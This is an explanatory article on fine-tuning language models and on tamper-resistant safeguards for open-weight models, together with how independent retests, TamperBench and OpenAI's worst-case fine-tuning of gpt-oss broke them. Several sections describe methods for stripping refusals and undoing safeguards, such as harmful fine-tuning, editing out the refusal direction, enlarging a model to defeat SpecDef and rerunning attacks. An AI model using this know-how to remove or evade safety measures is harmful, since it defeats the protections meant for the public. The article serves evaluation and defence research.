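| 2 July 2026 | Customers who have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
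| 23 October 2026 | Planned removal of fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano |
| 6 January 2027 | Remaining customers can no longer start training jobs |

OpenAI has since moved the cutoff for new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027 to 15 December 2026, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (4 December 2026), which quotes the company.

OpenAI's stated reason for closing self-serve fine-tuning is that fewer customers need it. In an email to developers, quoted in Sawers (2026), *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, the company said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats" and that prompting is now cheaper and faster. That fits OpenAI's 2023 examples of fine-tuning, which included getting a model to answer in German, keep to a data format or match a brand's tone. A newer model can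 do all of this when asked. But one customer, who posted the email on OpenAI's forum in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, thought the closure hurt the main appeal of using the company's services.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they were built on. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini for retirement on 14 January 2027. Until then, a customer may be using a fine-tuned model that was last tested for safety when it was trained, possibly more than a year earlier.

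### What customers can still buy

OpenAI's withdrawal hasn't ended fine-tuning of its models. In February 2026, Microsoft announced on its blog that it was extending training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). In May, it was still publishing instructions for its wider fine-tuning service. Microsoft now runs the checks on those models, using its four categories.

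Customers could still fine-tune other closed models in 2026. Sawers reported in May that businesses could fine-tune Gemini through Google and Claude through Amazon. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* still gave instructions in July.

Companies that train open-weight models for customers offer far more freedom. In *Together Post-Training*, online in November 2026, Together AI advertises training for models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, all from Chinese developers, and promises "custom models you own". Customers can train with example answers or reinforcement learning, and they write the training loop, the program that controls each training step.

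A host like Together AI can screen data and test finished models, as OpenAI and Microsoft do, but those controls apply only to people who use its service. OpenAI could refuse a job on GPT-4o and be fairly sure that the customer had no copy of the weights to train elsewhere. But if Together AI turned a customer away, that customer could download the same Qwen model and train it on rented hardware, without data screening, model testing or an account that could be suspended.

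## 2024 to 2026: safeguards built to survive fine-tuning

The only safeguards that come with a downloaded model are those built into its weights. Since 2024, researchers have tried to build safeguards that make harmful fine-tuning slow and expensive but leave the model useful for everything else. Tamper resistance is how well such a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, list four conditions for a good safeguard. Harmful training should take as many steps as possible. The model should do its ordinary work about as well as before, and it should still learn harmless new tasks at about the usual speed. The protection should also hold against harmful examples that the defender never saw. Let *g* measure harmfulness, let φ be the highest level the defender will accept, and let θ with subscript *t* be the weights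 after *t* steps of harmful training. The first condition then asks the defender to choose the released weights, θ₀, so as to achieve

$$\max_{\theta_0}\; \min\{\, t : g(\theta_t) > \phi \,\}$$

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so defenders can only hope to make the work onerous. The other three conditions rule out trivial ways to achieve this. For example, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that overwriting a model with noise would make it very resistant but useless.

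### Scrambling what harmful answers depend on

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in place, whereas representation noising tries to destroy the internal information that a harmful answer depends on. The developer trains the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The first term is the usual prediction penalty on harmless text, which keeps the model useful. The middle term measures, layer by layer, how far the model's internal activity on harmful text is from random noise, and training reduces this distance. The last term is the prediction penalty on harmful answers, with a minus sign so that training makes those answers less probable. The constants α and β set how much each term counts.

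Rosati and colleagues included the noise term because a model's early layers may still contain the information needed to produce harmful answers, even after training has made those answers improbable. Further training would then only have to reconnect that information to the model's output. Without the noise term, the model resisted weak attacks but not strong ones.

They tested the full method by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions with answers, at three learning rates. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the resulting models' answers from 0 to 1. The ordinary model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the protected model's score never exceeded 0.13. Training the ordinary model on 10,000 more examples of refusal before the attack didn't help, and its score still reached about 0.75.

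The team claimed resistance only to attacks whose data resembled the data used in the defence. They left out malicious code because the method needs a model that already refuses to some extent, and Llama 2 didn't refuse to write such code. One of their control experiments shows that the harmfulness score is a poor measure of ability. A model with random weights, and so no prior knowledge, scored as high as 0.86 after training on 10,000 harmful examples, by imitating them.

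### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, Tampering Attack Resistance or TAR, trains a model against simulated attackers. It works on two levels. At the inner level, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the current model for 64 steps. At the outer level, the defender checks how safe the attacked model is, then adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will do less damage. The defender repeats this 750 times in the main experiments. In symbols, the objective is

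$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\, D_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\, D_{\text{retain}})$$

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, or θ plus the change the attacker's training made. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over attacks drawn from a set 𝒜. The tamper-resistance loss (subscript TR) is low when the attacked model is still safe on the dataset of dangerous material. The second loss keeps the unattacked model useful by penalising poor predictions on ordinary text and changes in the model's internal activity on that text. The two λs set the balance between safety and usefulness.

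Much depends on how the defender defines "still safe". The team had more success with a loss that rewarded the attacked model for being uncertain about every next word than with the more obvious choice of making the attacker's own training penalty as high as possible. Under the obvious choice, the penalty rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell, so the attacker soon recovered. With the uncertainty loss, the simulated attackers eventually made no progress at any point in their 64 steps.

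The main experiments tested knowledge rather than refusal. The team first used a simpler method to suppress Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of three dangerous subjects, then used TAR to make the suppression last. They measured knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on expert topics related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Guessing scores 25 percent. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the results after tampering are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks.

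| Subject | Original model | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, original → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

An earlier method for suppressing knowledge cut the biosecurity score to 31.2 percent, but the attacks raised it back to 64.9 percent. TAR looked far better, although it lowered the general knowledge score by about 10.6 points.

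TAR did much less to preserve refusals, even by its inventors' own figures. After five fine-tuning attacks, the ordinary Llama model gave harmful answers in an average of 72.5 percent of attempts to get them, and the TAR version in 63.9 percent. TAR had also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 before any attack.

### Leaving dangerous subjects out of pretraining

Representation noising and TAR both try to suppress something a model has already learned. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this with material on biological threats in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Their filter checked documents in several stages and used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues. It also removed many harmless documents.

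An attacker who removes a filtered model's refusals must still teach it the subject, which takes suitable text and more training. If the filter works, the developer can claim that the model is unable to help with that subject, rather than that it refuses to, at least when the model is used on its own.

The claimed resistance, up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, was also much greater than for earlier methods. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that those steps cost about $200.

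Casper and colleagues, including O'Brien, conclude from several studies that filtering works for whole scientific fields but not for narrow scientific topics or for simple tendencies such as toxicity and refusal. It therefore can't make refusal itself last. Nobody yet knows how well it would work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Results also depend on the details of the filter, and OpenAI's researchers found one version ineffective on gpt-oss. A developer may discover such a failure only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

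A model can also look up information that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien's team found that their filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a relevant textbook or scientific paper. This matters more as developers connect models to search tools. Human experts are better than beginners at finding and using such sources, and models trained on the subject may have the same advantage over filtered ones, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test on large models.

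### Making further training fail

By 2026, Rosati was looking for a defence with mathematical guarantees. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) treat tamper resistance as a question of how fast training can converge, or settle on weights that do the new task well.

A model with a single weight *w* shows the idea. Suppose its training penalty is *Lw*²/2, a valley with its lowest point at zero, where a larger *L* means steeper sides. With learning rate η, each training step changes the weight to

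$$w_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta L)\,w$$

If the learning rate η is greater than 2/*L*, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last, and training diverges. With *L* at 10, any learning rate below 0.2 avoids this. With *L* at 10 million, the rate has to be below 0.0000002, and many language models stop learning at rates well above that because the steps are too small to have any effect.

The team's method, SpecDef, makes the loss valley steeper without changing the model's outputs. It picks a few weight matrices and multiplies some of their singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs) by a large number α. It then adds layers that cancel the stretching. Even with α set to a billion, scores on general tests changed by at most one point.

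The researchers tried to fine-tune protected versions of Llama 3.1 8B to restore suppressed biological knowledge and to make the model answer harmful questions. With α set to a million, the model broke down in every run. They count this as a success, since a broken model is no use to an attacker. But SpecDef blocks harmless training in the same way. A hospital could use the protected model but couldn't adapt it, so the method fails one of the four conditions that Rosati's earlier team set.

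They also proved that an attacker who understands the method can undo it by making the model bigger. If *M* is the largest singular value in a model with *n* layers, adding at most (*k* − 1)*n* layers is enough to reduce it to

$$M^{1/k}$$

For example, a value of one million falls to 100 when *k* is 3. The defender can always choose a larger *M*, but the computation the attacker needs then rises far more slowly than *M* does. In a test on a model with 360 million parameters, undoing an α of 100,000 took a model about four times the size of the protected one, and each training step took 2.7 seconds. When α was 10 million, the attacker needed a model ten times the size of the protected one, and each step took 7.5 seconds.

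The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such defences can prevent accidents and hinder an attacker with little money or skill, but can't protect against a capable one. They suggest other approaches, including encryption and hardware that checks what it is running.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

Qi, who had led the 2023 fine-tuning experiments, joined a group from Princeton and Google to check the first two methods. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the protected models that the inventors had released, using only the kinds of attack that the inventors claimed the models could resist.

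A new team repeated the original test of representation noising with the same code, data and settings, but ran each attack five times, shuffling the training examples into a different order each time. The inventors' code had always used the same order, so every run gave the same result. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five results was almost as harmful as for an unprotected model. When the team used standard training software instead of the inventors' own, the protection disappeared more consistently.

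TAR did no better. Its inventors had reported that two attacks left the biosecurity score at about chance and a third raised it to around 45 percent. Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, and each one raised the score above 60 percent at least once, close to the original model's score. The inventors' figures were within the range of the new results, so they were not false, but they came from too few attempts.

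The arithmetic makes this an easy mistake. If each run of an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose *p*, the chance that one run of the attack breaks the defence, is 0.3. A researcher who runs the attack once will probably see the defence hold, but an attacker who runs it five times has an 83 percent chance of breaking it at least once, which is enough.

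The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined obscured another weakness by reporting an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of one method on one dataset. Only two attacks used low-rank adapters, and TAR's inventors reported that those largely broke the safeguard. In a hypothetical example, if 26 attacks leave a model at 25 percent and two raise it to 65 percent, the average is only 27.9 percent, but an attacker would use one of the two that worked. That version also claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, whereas a later version claims resistance to hundreds.

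Even the low scores before an attack were partly misleading. The first released TAR model scored about 25 percent on biosecurity when testers took the answer letter it gave the highest probability. When they asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full replies, it scored more than 45 percent. The second release fixed this but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions. The team also found that TAR models answered some harmful requests that the original Llama would have refused, so adding a safeguard against one danger had weakened the safeguard against another.

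Qi and colleagues doubt that either method removes knowledge. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples largely restored the harmful answers that representation noising was supposed to have erased. Fine-tuning the TAR model on data from outside the suppressed subject largely restored its biosecurity score. Neither dataset could have taught the model what it had supposedly lost. TAR seems to have worked mainly by making training unstable in its first few steps. Its inventors had seen much the same weakness in a loss they rejected, and thought they had avoided it.

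In a harsher test in their 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned each model on biological material, using several training settings, until it scored more than 60 percent on the biosecurity questions. Representation noising, Rosati's earlier method, also failed this test. The table shows the average number of steps needed to pass 60 percent over three runs. "Held" means the model was still below 60 percent after 510 steps, and the number in brackets is its score at that point.

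| Model | Score before, percent | Gentlest setting | Stronger setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no safeguard | 48.2 | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| Representation noising | 32.5 | held (46.8) | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0 | held (30.7) | 66 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance | 40.8 | – | held (47.6) | 126 |

TAR looks almost perfect in one column but fails within 66 steps in the next. Filtering did best at the strongest setting but still lasted only 126 steps, far short of 10,000. The middle column probably makes filtering look better than it is, because the filtered model is a different model from the others and its unfiltered version learns little at settings gentler than the middle one. The results may also understate how well the safeguards work, because the original experiments may have measured success differently, and a score of 60 percent on a multiple-choice test doesn't show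 that anyone could use the knowledge.

Casper and colleagues see the same pattern across the field. Developers often report that their safeguards resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples or steps, but when other people test them, the best resist only several hundred steps. Defended models are also vulnerable to attacks other than fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that simple methods requiring few resources raised the success rate of attacks on these models from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent.

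### TamperBench

Each of these teams chose its own attacks and measures, which makes the defences hard to rank. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test them all the same way, and published the final version in August 2026. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already defended.

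They tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of a model and an attack, and kept the most harmful result. A judge scored answers from 0 to 1 for how far they complied and how specific and convincing they were. The team counted a result only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, had fallen by no more than a tenth. Without this condition, an attack that wrecks the model can seem to succeed. Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 to 18 percent when the training drove its harm score as high as possible.

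Even the most resistant of the 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller follow-up, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was less resistant than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart, scoring 0.93 against 0.83 under the same attack.

Besides using the five ready-made models, the team made others by applying seven published defences to three models. The table summarises how the main defences performed against full-strength attacks.

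| Defence | Harm after malicious attacks | Cost or benefit elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| TAR, inventors' release | Worst score 0.12 below the undefended model | MMLU-Pro score down from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack |
| TAR, rebuilt by the team | Average down from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model, no effect on two | – |
| CRL, inventors' release | Average 0.85, the same as undefended | Harm after benign fine-tuning 0.26, against 0.35 undefended |
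| Booster, RSN-Tune, SDD | Average within 0.04 of undefended on two models | – |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Average at least 0.70 on Llama models | Llama's MMLU-Pro score down from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 |

TAR resisted malicious attacks best, but its exam score fell by more than few users would accept. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. CRL, which trains a model to keep its internal patterns for harmful and harmless text apart, kept its general ability and gave some protection against accidental damage. It did nothing against determined attackers, but it may be more useful than TAR to a company that wants to stop its customers' fine-tuning from weakening refusal.

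Some defences did better when the researchers limited attacks to 64 steps and made only 2 percent of the training data harmful. After they tuned Booster's settings for this weaker attack, it cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but with the same settings it failed against the strong attack.

TamperBench's ranking applies to safeguards designed to preserve refusal. Hossain and colleagues didn't test models with filtered pretraining data, so their results don't show whether Deep Ignorance would have done better.

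### What a higher price is worth

Defenders reply that a safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable, as locks and passwords are. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that their attacker won't spend a large part of what it cost to pretrain the model, since someone with that much money could train an unrestricted model anyway. They also argue that developers have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that a model anyone can easily turn to dangerous uses may leave its developer open to a lawsuit. Qi and colleagues criticise the defences but agree that they may make attacks harder in some cases, and count protection against accidental damage as real progress.

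This reply is convincing for accidents. Someone who fine-tunes a model on support tickets isn't trying dozens of settings to find one that breaks the model's refusals, so even a weak safeguard may hold.

The case for these safeguards is much weaker for deliberate misuse, because removing them costs so little. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Even the $200 estimated for Deep Ignorance is within most people's reach, and only one person has to pay it if they then share the altered weights. These figures come from small models, and each step costs more on a large one. But according to *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, nobody has rigorously studied whether larger models need more steps or fewer. If they need more, the same safeguard might be a serious obstacle on a very large model. A shortage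 of suitable training data might also hold attackers back, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear by how much.

### What a claim of tamper resistance has to specify

Qi and colleagues compare a good claim about a safeguard to the rating on a safe. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Someone may still be able to open it, but a buyer can decide whether 15 minutes is enough. The claim "Our model is tamper-resistant" doesn't specify what tools an attacker had or how long the model withstood them.

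A developer's claim about a safeguard should name the types of attack tested. A developer who tested only fine-tuning should say so, because other changes to a model may defeat the same safeguard. The tests should also include attacks designed for this particular defence by someone who knows how it works. The claim should state how many examples the attacker used and whether they resembled those used to build the safeguard. It should also report tests with harmless data and with unrelated data, since both restored supposedly erased abilities in the retests.

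The equivalent of the 15 minutes is computing power. Steps alone are a poor measure because a step takes more computing on a bigger model or with a larger batch of examples, so the developer should also give a price or a number of GPU-hours. It should also report how many settings it tried, how many times it ran each one, and the worst result. For TAR's biosecurity safeguard, the figure to report is the retests' result of more than 60 percent, from the attack's best of five attempts, rather than the 35.2 percent average in the inventors' table.

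Finally, the developer has to report how much usefulness the model loses from the safeguard before any attack, including whether it can still learn harmless tasks, and how much it loses from the attack itself. Measuring only at the end of fine-tuning can miss a point when the attacked model complies with dangerous requests and is still capable enough to fulfill them. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, therefore measures the model throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into a single score.

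## 2025 and 2026: testing what a model can do once refusal is gone

If anyone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's refusals, a developer planning an open release needs to know what the model could do without them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's account of its tests on gpt-oss, criticises developers of earlier open-weight models for reporting only how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

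Removing refusal exposes abilities the model already has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that malicious actors can also fine-tune a model to perform better at a harmful task. Such training may give the model new abilities, so a worst-case test has to include it as well as the removal of refusal.

### Measuring the safety gap

The research organisation FAR.AI has built free software that removes a model's refusals and tests the model before and after. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) define a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in this capability between the released model and the same model with its refusals removed.

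The direct way to measure it would be to ask realistic dangerous questions and compare the answers with those of experts. The team knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could itself be dangerous. They measured knowledge and willingness separately instead, then multiplied the two:

$$E = A \times C, \qquad \text{safety gap} = E_{\text{stripped}} - E_{\text{released}}$$

*A* is the model's accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that researchers also used on tamper-resistant models. Models rarely refuse its questions because most are harmless in themselves. In case a model does refuse, the software ignores the written reply and uses the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. *C* is the share of dangerous requests that the model complies with, according to an automated judge. To measure this, the team used another model to write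 1,111 open-ended requests about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, because existing sets mostly covered ordinary crime.

For example, a model with an accuracy of 0.70 that complies with 5 percent of dangerous requests as released has an effective dangerous capability of 0.70 × 0.05, or 0.035. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 95 percent without teaching the model anything about weapons or changing its accuracy, the figure becomes 0.665, nineteen times as high, and the safety gap is 0.63.

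Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 models of five sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing refusal by fine-tuning each on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from about 55 percent for the smallest model to about 85 percent for the largest, and removing refusal hardly changed it. Most of the released models complied with fewer than 5 percent of the dangerous biology requests, but the 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.3, complied much more often. After refusal was removed, compliance reached up to 95 percent.

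The safety gap therefore grew with size. If both the smallest and largest models complied with 95 percent of requests, their effective dangerous capability would be about 0.52 and 0.81, respectively. In the released versions, effective dangerous capability stayed roughly flat and mostly below 0.05, because the larger models had more knowledge but also refused well. A developer that tested only released versions would have seen almost no increase in danger between the smallest model and the largest.

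The product is a rough measure because multiplying the two averages assumes that knowledge and willingness are unrelated. A model with an accuracy of 0.5 and a compliance rate of 0.5 scores 0.25, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero, if it complies only on the subjects it gets wrong, to 0.5, if it complies only on those it gets right. The possible error is much smaller when compliance is close to 1. With an accuracy of 0.70 and compliance of 0.95, the true figure must be between 0.65 and 0.70.

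Even at high compliance, the score can overstate what a model knows, because guessing earns 25 percent on WMDP. A model that knew no biology but answered 95 percent of requests would still score about 0.24. Dombrowski and colleagues add that the score is too high if models do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones used in their place. The scores are useful for comparing a model with its altered version, or a small model with a large one, but they don't measure the probability that someone could build a weapon.

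The team studied only two model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and says it would need to study more to show that the gap always widens with size. In mid-2025, the team found no public evidence that the leading open-weight developers were making such comparisons. Meta reported that it had assessed weapons risks but didn't give its methods or results, and Alibaba's brief safety test of Qwen 2.5 covered only the model as released.

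### What removing refusal can cost

If removing refusal reliably damaged a model, that damage would be a kind of safeguard.

Fine-tuning can do some damage that multiple-choice tests miss. Dombrowski and colleagues also asked their models 100 harmless trivia questions and had Claude 3.5 Haiku grade the replies. Fine-tuning typically lowered the grade by 10 to 30 percentage points, although accuracy on the multiple-choice WMDP test barely changed. Training on harmless examples caused a similar loss, so the harmful content was probably not the cause. The loss was smaller in larger models, and it was close to zero when the team suppressed the refusal direction using the weight edit that Arditi and colleagues described in 2024.

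In April 2026, Halloran compared the two approaches in six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. One version of each model had its refusal direction removed, while the other was fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, 2 percent of them harmful. Across seven tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions, scores fell by an average of 13.4 percent after fine-tuning and 2.2 percent after removal of the refusal direction. The table shows two of the six models, with all figures in percent.

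| Model | Refusals | MMLU | Following instructions | Summaries with false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 98.4 | 68.3 | 79.9 | 54.7 |
| – after fine-tuning | 24.9 | 58.1 | 30.9 | 96.7 |
| – after editing | 9.9 | 68.2 | 80.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 4B (reasoning), original | 81.2 | 68.5 | 38.0 | 38.7 |
| – after fine-tuning | 34.8 | 63.9 | 37.4 | 69.3 |
| – after editing | 70.6 | 64.1 | 38.5 | 37.3 |

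The fine-tuned Llama lost most of its refusals, but it also ignored most instructions and put false statements in nearly every summary. The edited Llama refused even fewer requests and performed as well as the original. Editing worked far less well on the reasoning model, which kept most of its refusals and still lost more than four points on MMLU.

Halloran also gave the models 1,000 requests for help with cyber attacks. Editing raised the share of answers judged helpful in all six models, but fine-tuning lowered it in three. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the original Llama 3.1 8B already gave helpful answers 98.1 percent of the time, leaving almost no room for improvement, and because a judge scored the written answers without anyone trying the attacks.

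The heavy losses in Halloran's experiment seem to come from the particular training it used, in which most of the data had nothing to do with answering users' questions. Careful fine-tuning can do much less damage, as it did with GPT-4 in 2023 and with gpt-oss. An attacker can try several methods and keep the best result, so a developer can't count on fine-tuning to damage the model. The damage can also make the developer's own tests misleading. If the developer removes refusal clumsily and the model then performs poorly on dangerous tasks, the test has measured the effect of bad training.

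### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

Worst-case fine-tuning is a test in which a developer trains its own model to be as dangerous as possible before deciding whether to release it. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models.

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could do a lot of extra training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate the attacker, OpenAI used its own best training methods, the ones behind its reasoning models.

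OpenAI tested gpt-oss for the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had recently treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, so a strong result for gpt-oss was a real possibility. OpenAI didn't test the framework's third category, AI self-improvement, because it thought the model was far from High there and that a little extra training wouldn't change this.

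#### Biology

In one stage of reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. In another, it taught the model to use a web browser while reasoning, because browsing had raised biology scores in earlier OpenAI models. It also trained the model on specialist data from public and internal biology question sets. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI built a set of exercises in that skill too.

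OpenAI ran four main tests. The expert scores in the table are approximate for the written answers. For the rest, the table gives the score of an expert who did better than about 80 percent of the other experts.

| Test | Expert mark, percent | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating a biological threat | 20 | Above |
| Multiple choice on practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 63 | Above |
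| Finding errors in published lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54 | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4 | Below |

On the written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused every question. The fine-tuned version, which started from almost the same weights, scored higher than the experts. A reader who saw only the first score might conclude that gpt-oss could not give useful answers on the subject.

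OpenAI compared the result with o3, a closed model that it had already judged to be below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice test and lower on the other three. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows o3 ahead on the multiple-choice test too, perhaps because the experiment used a near-final version of the model. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more automated tests, and the two models did about equally well on average. After a wider assessment that included design tasks and attempts by its staff to draw out dangerous help, SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 and gave answers with less depth.

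The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model, but usually not by much. It was about level with Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the multiple-choice test, and slightly ahead of DeepSeek's R1 on published procedures. It had a clear lead only on unpublished procedures. OpenAI gave none of the rival models the same extra training, so the comparison favored gpt-oss. OpenAI was asking whether its release would add much to what people could already download, so this bias errs on the side of caution.

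#### Cybersecurity

For the cyber version, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. The model had a command line, standard security tools and a browser that blocked pages containing solutions. OpenAI held back the professional-level challenges and five small simulated networks for the final test. In each network, the model had to carry out an attack from start to finish.

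This training had very little effect. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and were still 3 percentage points below o3's, according to the model card. Neither model broke into any of the simulated networks unaided. OpenAI tried other ways to improve the model's performance, including training on successful solutions by an early version of o3 and letting gpt-oss choose among several possible next moves, but none added more than four points.

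Removing refusals and adding the browser had produced most of the biology gains, but neither helped on the cyber tests. The original gpt-oss never refused those tests. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74 percent of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 percent. Most of its failures came from mistakes that aren't specific to cybersecurity, such as misjudging how long commands would take, handling tools badly and abandoning promising approaches too early.

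OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such results, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after this training. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August 2025, and wrote in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the findings "contributed to our decision to release the model". It describes the decision as a judgement that also considered threat models and available safeguards, and doesn't claim in the paper that the findings settle the risk by themselves.

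### What the outside reviewers were allowed to check

OpenAI showed its methods in advance to SecureBio, to the computer scientist Daniel Kang and to METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent.

METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and published its own account of the process. OpenAI counts nine of the 17 as adopted, whereas METR's table adds up to eight. The review led OpenAI to correct an early version of ProtocolQA, which had overstated how well models did, and to retest every model. The exercises in finding planted errors also answered METR's request for training data that resembled the test more closely.

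METR cared about ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had fallen short of the expert mark, having beaten it on the other three. OpenAI's decision about whether a model was High therefore depended heavily on a single skill, debugging laboratory procedures. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added for gpt-oss, gives that judgement some independent support, because o3 and gpt-oss both fall below the expert mark there too.

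METR's main complaint was about the threshold for calling a model High. It had asked for clear criteria and the reasons behind them. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't reveal them or explain how it had registered them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss fell short of certain expert scores, but they can't check whether those scores were the right threshold or whether OpenAI would have withheld the weights if the model had crossed it.

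The review's terms were also narrow. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make in 14 working days, and OpenAI didn't ask it whether releasing the weights was a good idea. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. METR says that this didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had it edit the passage on thresholds to remove a comparison with an earlier draft of the paper. The review supports the claim that OpenAI seriously tried to draw out dangerous abilities, but it isn't an independent finding that the model was safe to release.

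### How much a failed attempt proves

An inability claim about open weights needs an upper limit on what anyone could get out of them. An experiment yields the best score that the testers managed to reach. If *T* is the set of methods they tried, *A* the set that attackers will ever try, and *s*(*m*) the model's score after method *m*, then

$$\max_{m \in T} s(m) \;\le\; \max_{m \in T \cup A} s(m)$$

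The developer measures the highest score it can get from the model, but has to make a claim about the highest score any attacker could ever get. The two are equal only if no attacker finds a better method than the developer's best. Suppose a developer sets its limit at 50 points and its strongest attempt reaches 43. If better training later adds 4 points and better software adds 5, the model reaches 52 and exceeds the limit, even though every published number was correct.

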